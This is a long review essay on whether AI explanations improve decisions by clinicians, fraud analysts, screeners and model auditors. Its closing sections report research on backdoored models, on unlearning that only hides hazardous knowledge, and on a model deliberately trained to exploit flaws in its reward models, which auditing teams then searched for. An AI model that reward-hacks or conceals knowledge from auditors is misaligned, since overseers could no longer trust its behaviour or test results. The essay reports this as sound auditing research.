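Many medical decisions have no agreed right answer, so researchers measure whether an explanation makes doctors follow advice more closely. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 simulated patients. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with a list of the facts that had most influenced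 it.

Compared with having only the data, seeing other doctors' doses changed the fluid dose that doctors chose by an average of 70 ml an hour. Seeing the AI's dose changed it by 90 ml, or by 85 ml when the dose came with an explanation. The results for the other drug were similar. The explanation therefore did not increase the AI's influence.

Greater influence would have been a benefit only if the AI's doses were better than the doctors' own, which this experiment could not show. The measure of influence includes changes in either direction, so a doctor who moved away from the AI's suggestion would still count as influenced by it.

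The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them highly followed the AI no more closely than the others. Several said the listed facts made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI may be useful precisely when it finds patterns that doctors don't know about, and explanations based on such patterns will look wrong to them.

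*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of triage, in which doctors decide who gets scarce treatment. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna read the records of 59 real patients and estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care. They then saw a computer's estimate, with or without an explanation, and gave a second estimate.

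The researchers measured how far the second estimate moved towards the computer's:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A physician who moves from 40% to 46% after receiving advice of 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.115).

This study is weak evidence about real explanations, because the ones it used were largely made up. They were charts showing random values for the importance of various factors, some of them fictional. The study is better seen as a test of whether the mere appearance of an explanation makes physicians follow advice, and it found no sign that it does.

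It did find an effect on trust. Months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the system without them a 4. The explanations were invented and the two systems had given identical advice, so a hospital that chose the more trusted system would have gained no better advice.

### Strep throat and insulin

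Some studies can't isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from symptoms and a photograph. Each clinician judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four different cases with a mock-up of an AI. The clinicians were more accurate with the mock-up.

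Every group that saw the AI's prediction also saw something the researchers counted as an explanation. One group saw figures for the AI's accuracy, another saw how much signs such as pus and redness had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw similar and contrasting cases. The group with accuracy figures came closest to seeing the prediction alone, since such figures describe how well a model performs rather than why it gave an answer. But the main comparison was with the Centor score, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

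The comparison also favoured the AI in other ways. The AI was right in every case. The Centor score put the chance of strep at 11–17% even for patients who had it, so a clinician who took that figure literally would have wrongly answered "no". The clinicians still said they trusted the AI less than the Centor score, and they ordered more confirmatory tests when using the AI.

A system can be in daily use without any evidence that its explanations help in that setting. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai introduced an AI that recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians can click on a recommended dose to see the ten facts that most influenced it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate study in which clinicians chose doses without AI, with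 the AI's dose alone, and with the dose and its explanation. Junior clinicians became more accurate with the explained system, while senior clinicians hardly changed. Both groups became more confident. These results don't show how often clinicians on the wards open the explanations, or whether the explanations improve patients' blood sugar.

The program He and colleagues used to build the explanations searches for importance scores that fit the model's behaviour, but it also penalises scores that conflict with medical knowledge. Three specialists reviewed the results and revised the rules until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. Doctors may find such explanations easier to accept, but if the model had learned something medically absurd, the penalty would tend to hide it. When specialists later judged the explanations more "correct", they were comparing them with medical knowledge,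 not with what the model computes.

### Two answers from the same fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same fraud analysts, at the same online retailer, reached opposite conclusions about explanations. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed real payments. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

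The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding any of the three kinds of explanation to the score recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with new payments and a setup closer to the analysts' real work. The share of fraudulent payments was the true 15%, instead of the 50% used in the first experiment. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers counted lost revenue as well as wrong decisions, added random and irrelevant explanations for comparison, and collected 500 decisions in each condition instead of 200 or 300. This time they found no evidence that explanations helped analysts more than the score alone.

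An invented example shows how the share of fraud and the measure of success can change the answer. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so they catch more fraud but block more honest customers. Every payment is $100. A missed fraud costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts, and blocking an honest customer costs $80 on average. An honest customer whose payment goes through is worth $400, counting future purchases.

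| | Score only | Score and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent payments blocked | 50% | 60% |
| Honest payments approved | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy if half of payments are fraudulent | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy if 15% are fraudulent | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| Possible revenue lost if 15% are fraudulent | 8.6% | 8.1% |

The analysts behave identically in the last three rows. The explanation seems to help in the balanced sample and to do harm in the realistic one, yet it saves the retailer money.

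The second experiment is better evidence of what explanations do at this retailer, but it does not prove that they are useless there. With 15% fraud, 500 payments include only about 75 fraudulent ones, compared with about 150 in 300 payments from the balanced sample, so a few expensive frauds can change the revenue figure substantially. Both experiments also relied on the same few analysts, and so much changed between the experiments that nobody can tell which change reversed the result.

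### Annotated brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes an experiment in which doctors looked for bleeding in head scans. Yesil Science reported on the experiment in October 2026 in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees each reviewed 50 scans three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

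Yesil Science gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy (interval 1.49 to 2.28). If doctors were right 80% of the time on their own, that would mean about 88% with annotated advice. However, the figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also seems to cover only the cases in which the advice was right, which would leave out the harm from wrong advice.

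The experiment included predictions without annotations, so it can test the effect of the explanation. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations made doctors less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. These results support the use of explanations, but the odds ratio of 1.84 makes that support look stronger than it is.

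Gaube and colleagues also found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports the same result from simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. When doctors ignore a good AI, an explanation can help just by making them follow its advice more often.

### Why the results differ

The benefit of listening more depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Senoner and colleagues' radiology experiment, heatmaps raised the acceptance of right advice by 9.7 points and lowered the overruling of wrong advice by 6.9 points. If radiologists always reacted like this, the effect on their decisions would be:

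| Share of advice that is wrong | Change in correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | +9.7 points |
| 10%, as in the experiment | +8.0 points |
| 20% | +6.4 points |
| 50% | +1.4 points |
| 60% | −0.3 points |

An experiment with little wrong advice can make a persuasive explanation look like an informative one. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* is an extreme case because all the advice in the study was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was annotated and labelled as coming from an AI.

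Users may be slow to notice that an AI has got worse, though those who do notice might become warier, which would reduce the losses in the table. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

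The accuracy of the AI relative to its users matters too. The factory workers who saw only a score did much worse than the AI alone, so they had much more to gain from trusting it than professionals who already make good use of a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

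An explanation probably also helps more when the user can check it. A user checking for a missing component or a small bleed can almost settle the question by looking at the marked place. For the patients with respiratory failure, a heatmap can mark a cloudy patch of lung, but the clinician still has to decide which disease caused it. A list of facts behind an insulin dose or a fraud score gives the user even less to check. The neurosurgeons' result shows that a heatmap alone does not guarantee a gain.

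Written explanations may also differ in how well they help people check a model's answer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists diagnosed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may work better because radiologists can compare each step with the image, but other differences between the formats could also explain the result.

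## Field experiments and records from systems in use

The radiologists and clinicians in the experiments above judged old X-rays or simulated patients, and no one's treatment depended on their answers. Evidence from organisations at work comes closer to showing whether an explanation improves operational performance. Little such evidence exists, and much of it compares a readable model with an opaque one, or AI with no AI, which doesn't quite test the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction.

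### Sending stock to shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decide how many products to send to each shop. Sending too few loses sales, and sending too many leaves unsold stock. The employees got recommendations from two algorithms that performed about equally well. One was interpretable, meaning that people could understand how it reached its recommendations, and the other was not.

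When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted fewer recommendations from the readable algorithm than from the opaque one, and they made worse decisions as a result. In most laboratory experiments, by contrast, explanations have made people more likely to accept recommendations.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made stocking decisions. They concluded that people who could follow the readable algorithm's reasoning overestimated their own understanding of the business and tried to correct recommendations that were already good. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. Suppose the readable algorithm recommends ten coats for a shop, partly because the shop sold ten last month. An employee who remembers that last month was unusually cold might send six, without realising that the algorithm already allows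 for the weather. If the opaque algorithm recommends ten coats, the employee sees no reasoning to dispute.

The interviews also suggested a reason to trust the opaque algorithm. Respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it, and employees who were unsure what to do could rely on those colleagues' judgment. Some of the opaque algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from this endorsement rather than from its opacity, and a company could get the same endorsement for a readable algorithm.

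The experiment also does not measure the explanation effect as Guo and colleagues define it, because the two groups of recommendations came from different algorithms. Even if two algorithms are equally accurate overall, one may make mistakes that are easier to spot. To isolate the effect of readability, the company would have to use the readable algorithm for everyone and hide its workings from half the employees.

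The result is still a serious problem for the view that people make better use of a model they can read. Overruling a recommendation helps only if the employee has information the algorithm lacks, and employees can't always tell whether they do by seeing how the algorithm works.

### Screening applications to MIT Solve

A second field experiment kept the AI's recommendations the same and varied only whether people saw reasons for them. MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for social enterprises. Its staff usually reject about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could help with this initial screening.

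In the study, 228 people screened 48 applications chosen from the 531 submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. They used MIT Solve's five criteria, and an application must meet all five to pass. Three criteria are mostly factual, such as whether the applicant has built a prototype. The other two require judgment, such as whether the application is good enough to be worth a judge's time.

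Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or with the verdicts and a written rationale. Each person worked in two of these three conditions, chosen and ordered at random. They made 3,002 decisions in total. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4, including when they could not see its verdict.

| GPT-4's verdict | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
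| Pass (20 applications) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a judgment criterion (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the rise in agreement came from seeing GPT-4's verdict. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of judgment, where it raised agreement by about 12 points (*p* = 0.006). A fluent argument can more easily persuade screeners on such matters because they can't look up whether an application deserves a judge's time, as they can look up whether there is a prototype.

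A conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. That figure compares screeners with and without AI, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Across all applications, the rationale added only about 2 points to the agreement rate.

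#### Did the rationales improve the decisions?

MIT Solve's judges separately rated every application, typically at about 3.5 to 4. If screeners choose well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The next table shows this difference, calculated from the regression results in *The Narrative AI Advantage*.

| Judges' rating of | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
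| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap, so both seem to have improved the choices. The verdict alone did slightly better than the verdict with a rationale on three ratings and slightly worse on feasibility, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

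The researchers have described this result differently over time. *The Narrative AI Advantage* concludes that people who saw only verdicts chose better than both other groups, a stronger claim than its figures support. The conference paper reports that both AI groups did better than people without AI and that the rationales added nothing to the verdicts. According to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version finds that verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with rationales did not, because the rationales led people to reject many applications that an expert panel wanted to keep.

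The newer version may differ because it measures quality differently. Its four experts classified each decision as right or wrong, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), by the technology consultancy Okoone. A yes-or-no standard can give different results from average ratings, especially for applications near the borderline. In all the versions, adding a rationale did not improve on the verdict alone. It is much less certain that rationales cancelled out the benefit of the verdicts.

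#### How close this was to real screening

The applications and criteria were real, but the working conditions were partly artificial. Wright describes the 228 screeners as experienced, but 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Their inclusion may not matter much, since Lane and colleagues found that AI changed the overall pass rates of experts and non-experts by similar amounts.

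The time limit probably matters more. A timer limited screeners to two and a half minutes per application, and a rationale of around 200 words takes most of a minute to read. Screeners with rationales took no longer than the others, so any time they spent reading a rationale reduced their time on the application. A screener with an hour per application might use the same text to find things to check.

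The results on rejected applications also depend on the threshold for rejection. GPT-4 gave each application a percentage for each criterion, and the system recommended rejection if any percentage was below 75%. Lane and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of the applications. A lower threshold would have produced fewer rejections and probably fewer wrong ones, so persuasive rationales would have done less harm.

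The extra compliance came from only 17 applications. Each was screened many times, but 17 is a small sample for judging how often GPT-4 wrongly rejects promising ideas. The study also measured quality by other people's opinions of the applications. The projects' actual success would be better evidence, but MIT Solve would find it hard to learn how a rejected project might have done with its support.

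### What a hospital's alert records show

Organisations that never run an experiment still keep records of what their staff do. Hospital software, for instance, logs the alerts it shows doctors and nurses and how they respond. Staff reject most alerts, and people who see too many useless ones may start to ignore important ones.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used such records to look for alerts that Vanderbilt University Medical Center could do without. They took almost three million alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which staff had accepted 12.3%, and trained a model to predict whether someone would accept an alert. They then used explanation methods to extract if-then rules for when staff were unlikely to accept one. One rule concerned a warning against giving certain painkillers during pregnancy,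 which staff rarely accepted on the ward for women who had just given birth. This led to an obvious suggestion to stop showing the warning there. Only the people who maintain the alerts needed to see these explanations, not the doctors and nurses who receive the alerts.

The process produced 1,727 suggestions that met the researchers' statistical criteria. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and clinicians judged another 20 to be correct. Liu and colleagues estimate that these 96 suggestions could have eliminated 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

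That figure is an estimate from old records, not a realised benefit. Most of the 96 suggestions matched changes that the hospital made without them. For example, the hospital stopped showing the painkiller warning on the postnatal ward in August 2020. These matches show that the method can find sensible changes, but the hospital gains from them only if the method finds them sooner. It might have done so in some cases, since the hospital made one of the matching changes only in March 2023, more than two years after the data ended.

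Two alerts account for 92% of the estimated savings: a reminder to mark a patient as having arrived in bed, and a warning that a new patient's medicine list is incomplete. The total also includes about 9,000 alerts about offering naloxone, a treatment for opioid overdose, although the hospital rejected at least one suggested change to that alert because of state law.

Removing alerts also carries a risk. The researchers kept a rule only if staff had rejected more than 98% of the alerts it covered, so staff may have accepted up to 2% of the eliminated alerts, or about 5,600. Some of those might have prevented harm. To measure the actual benefit, the hospital would have to remove the alerts, count the interruptions staff were spared, and check whether patients missed any care they needed.

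The records also can't show whether staff were right to reject an alert. One suggestion was to stop showing psychiatric consultants a suicide-risk alert because they seldom accepted it. Clinicians rejected the suggestion and said the consultants might need more training. The explanation may have described the model and the consultants' behaviour correctly, but hiding the alert could have been dangerous.

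The study also does not show that the hospital needed explainable AI to find these changes. An analyst with a table of acceptance rates for each alert and ward might have found many of them.

#### Records of who opens an explanation

Many systems show the explanation only when the user presses a button, as the insulin system in Shanghai does, so a log can record who opens it and when. These records can show whether anyone uses the explanations, and whether people stop opening them after the first month or late in a shift.

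It is tempting to go further and compare decisions made with the explanation open and closed, but this can be very misleading. People tend to open explanations when they are unsure. Suppose a retailer's analysts review 800 easy payments and 200 hard ones, and the explanations have no effect at all. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Payments | Share correct | Explanation opened | Explanation not opened |
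| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 800 | 95% | 80 | 720 |
| Hard | 200 | 70% | 120 | 80 |
| Share correct overall | | 90% | 80% | 92.5% |

The log would show analysts doing 12.5 points worse when they opened an explanation, only because they opened it mostly for hard payments. The bias can also go the other way, if the most careful analysts open explanations most often. A retailer can avoid both problems by randomly choosing which payments have the explanation button, then comparing results for all of those payments with results for all the others, whether or not anyone pressed it.

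### Readable scores and before-and-after comparisons

Some hospitals use models simple enough for doctors to calculate by hand. One is the 2HELPS2B score, which estimates a patient's risk of having a seizure. It adds up points for certain patterns on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and for a history of seizures. Doctors can use the score to decide how long to keep a patient on continuous EEG monitoring, which requires scarce machines and trained staff.

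Most evidence about such scores concerns their predictions. For example, *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied 2HELPS2B to 670 EEGs from a hospital in Taiwan. Studies like this can show whether patients with high scores have more seizures, but not whether patients do better when their doctors know the score.

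*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes routine use of the 2HELPS2B score in a hospital system with one university hospital, two community hospitals and 12 EEG machines. Most doctors at the community hospitals are not epilepsy specialists, and some low-risk patients stayed on monitoring for a long time without any effect on their treatment. The specialists who read the EEGs began including the score in their reports to give the other doctors clearer guidance on the risk and on how long to monitor.

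If monitoring times fall after a change like this, the score's readability may have little to do with it. A doctor can follow advice to stop monitoring without knowing how the risk was calculated, and an opaque model that gave the same advice might save just as much time. Readability could still help in other ways, since a hospital can add up a few points without special software and a specialist can check each point against the recording. A hospital could measure what seeing the points adds for the treating doctors by giving all of them the same risk and advice but showing the points to only half.

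A more general weakness of comparing results before and after a system arrives is that many things change at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average monitoring time at a hospital falls from 40 hours to 28 after it introduces a readable score. At a similar hospital that made no changes, the average falls from 40 hours to 35 over the same months, perhaps because staff shortages affected both. If the average would otherwise have fallen equally at both hospitals, the first hospital's new arrangement reduced it by about 7 hours, not 12.

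Even those 7 hours are the combined effect of everything the hospital introduced. The doctors got a new estimate of risk, could see the points behind it, and probably had some training. They may also have paid more attention to monitoring times because they knew they were being studied. The hospital could separate these effects only by introducing the changes separately, for example by giving some wards the training or the risk estimate first.

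Attention can also fall when a system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model to argue that people have less reason to stay alert when an AI is better. In theory, a person with a very good AI could make worse decisions than a person with a weaker one. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, giving some recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varying the quality of those recommendations.

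Companies often upgrade a model and add explanations at the same time. If accuracy then stays the same, the explanations might have had no effect, or they might have helped just enough to offset a loss in users' attention. Records from before and after the launch can't show which happened, however many decisions they contain.

### A randomised trial of a whole system

Randomisation solves part of this problem. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results.

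Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They are an important measure because screening can also detect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding more of those doesn't help patients. Earlier results from the trial, as ecancer reported in January 2026, showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

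This is far stronger evidence of performance in operation than any available for explanations. The women were ordinary patients, the radiologists were doing their normal work, and the outcomes include cancers that screening missed. Because the assignment was random, a general improvement in equipment or training would have affected both groups.

However, the trial can't show what the marks on the images contributed, because the AI group had the marks, the risk scores and the change in the number of readers all at once. The marks resemble the annotations that helped doctors find bleeding in brain scans, and could count as a simple form of explanation. They might have caused much of the rise in detection, or none of it. They are unlikely to explain the reduction in radiologists' work, which came mainly from having one radiologist instead of two read most of the mammograms.

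A third group of radiologists, with the same scores and the same rule for the number of readers but without the marks, could have shown whether the marks help radiologists find cancer. A company that claims they do needs that comparison, but a health service deciding whether to adopt the whole system does not.

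## Explanations used by developers and auditors to find and fix faults

For developers and auditors, such as the staff who maintain the alerts at Vanderbilt, the evidence that an explanation helps is that they found a fault or improved the model. It is easy to forget to compare this with the same work done without the explanation. A developer who finds a fault while looking at an explanation will naturally credit the explanation, even if an hour spent reading the model's mistakes would have revealed the same fault.

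Much of the relevant research is called interpretability, which here mostly means studying the inside of a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs.

### A standard for useful findings

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work by what it enables people to do. The paper calls a piece of work actionable if its findings about a model lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability itself. Calling work actionable is therefore a causal claim, like the claim that an explanation improves a user's decisions.

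Research on explanations can be graded on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action they propose. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and a full specification with implementation details scores high. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A paper that sets out a precise repair nobody has tried can score high on concreteness but low on validation.

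Under their checklist, researchers should choose a specific problem, say who will act on the findings, and spell out the action. Where possible, they should then carry out the action themselves, on large models and real data, and show that it beats simpler methods. This last step is the most demanding, because interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. For example, a developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests more often could write better instructions or train the model on more examples of refusals. An interpretability method deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond these simpler methods, and it should leave the model's other abilities intact.

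Researchers who aim for practical results do not always achieve them. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

#### Choosing what a robot learns from

One of the successes that Orgad and colleagues list uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers had left out a particular training example, without retraining the model. Influence functions therefore explain a behaviour by identifying the training examples that led to it. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy.

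Agia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Some demonstrations do more harm than good, for instance because the demonstrator was clumsy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and the influence function estimates that it would succeed in 60.3% without one of the demonstrations. That demonstration is slightly harmful, so a developer can delete it. By choosing data this way, Agia and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

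The action here is definite, and the robot's success rate directly measures whether it worked. The right comparison is with a robot trained on a random third of the demonstrations, which would separate the value of the influence scores from the effect of a smaller dataset. If the demonstrations are repetitive, that robot might do nearly as well.

The result also doesn't depend on anyone understanding the robot, because a program could delete every demonstration with a bad score without anyone looking at them. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a better robot, but it means the success is not evidence that explanations help developers think.

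#### Steering a language model

Interpretability methods have done worse at steering, which means changing how a language model responds without building a new one. For example, a researcher might find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a topic and strengthen it so that the model talks about the topic more. A developer can also ask for the topic in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on suitable examples. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared these approaches. According to Orgad and colleagues, it showed that prompting and fine-tuning often work better than interpretability methods.

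The researcher in this case may have identified the right pattern, but the finding is of little use for steering the model if typing a sentence works better.

The choice of method can also depend on whether the developer has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because they needed no labelled examples, they could be a sensible choice for a new kind of harmful text that nobody has labelled yet. The same neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

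### Planting a fault

Faults in real models are hard to use as tests because nobody has a complete list of them to check an auditor's answers against. Researchers can instead train a model to have a known defect, give explanations of the model to someone who doesn't know what the defect is, and see whether that person finds it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early example. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the real task, such as a label that one hospital prints on the X-rays of its sickest patients. Adebayo and colleagues added artificial signals to images so that their models would verifiably rely on them, then tested feature attribution, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most.

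The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know in advance what the signal was, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can show that a model used the background, but not that it responded to the blur. LIME exposed the flaw in the classifier of religious posts because LIME's explanation was a list of words, which a reader could recognise as irrelevant.

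Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution could suggest that a model relied on a spurious signal when it did not. An experiment should therefore include sound models as well as faulty ones. Suppose auditors inspect 20 models, half of them with a planted fault, and get these invented results:

| | Faulty models caught (of 10) | Sound models wrongly accused (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
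| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| With explanations | 8 | 5 | 13 |

An experiment with only the faulty models would show that explanations raised the detection rate from 50% to 80%, but not that they also led to four extra false alarms, each of which could take up weeks of a development team's time.

#### Was the model trained on toxic comments?

Guo and colleagues included a sound model in the audit experiment mentioned at the start. They trained two language models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The auditor had to say which kind it was examining. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. The five types of explanation showed between one and five of the most important features.

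| Features shown | Change in the auditor's accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | +2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | +3 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | +4 | 3 to 5 |

(The interval for two features is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint.)

Guo and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same explanations. Three features gave that reasoner nearly all the useful information. The actual auditor kept improving up to five features, perhaps because repeated hints made the pattern easier to notice, but still used only part of the information they contained. The researchers suggest that training might help auditors use more of it.

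The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result is weak evidence about people but more direct evidence about automated auditing, in which a language model would do the inspecting.

A more serious limit is that the experiment had only one model of each kind. Two models trained on different data differ in many ways, and an auditor could tell this pair apart by a difference that isn't a general sign of toxic training data. Testing the method on several new pairs would show whether it works beyond the first one.

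#### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of their models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. An explanation is useful here because a model that still has the knowledge can give the same wrong answers on a test as one that has lost it. A developer who looked only at the answers might release a model that still has the knowledge, thinking it had been removed.

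This kind of audit needs the model's internal numbers from before and after fine-tuning. A company can collect these numbers from its own models, but an outside auditor often has no access to them. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's internals, and that the powerful models that cause most concern are often proprietary.

### Searching for a hidden objective

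*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test with human auditors, an exercise by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting supposed flaws in the programs that rate its answers during training. One such flaw was that the programs rated recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

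The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. It is tempting to count this as a success for interpretability, but the teams' access makes that hard to justify:

| | Had the training data | Did not have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could inspect the model's internals | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| Could only send it prompts | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

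The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the unsuccessful team had neither. The difference in results could be due to the internals, the data, both together, or the skill of one team. The data alone might have been enough, since it included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. To find out what the interpretability tools contributed, Anthropic would have needed several teams with only the internals and several with only the data.

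The exercise showed that people can find a hidden objective in a language model when they have generous access, but it can't show how much explanations helped them.

#### A later test without the training data

More recent work has begun to fill one of the empty cells. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents audited the same deliberately misaligned model. Some of the agents had a new tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

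The tool consists of two language models. The first receives an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the audited model's internal state at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original:

error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

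where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. As Anthropic acknowledges, nobody can directly check what an activation means, so the training treats a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The finished descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

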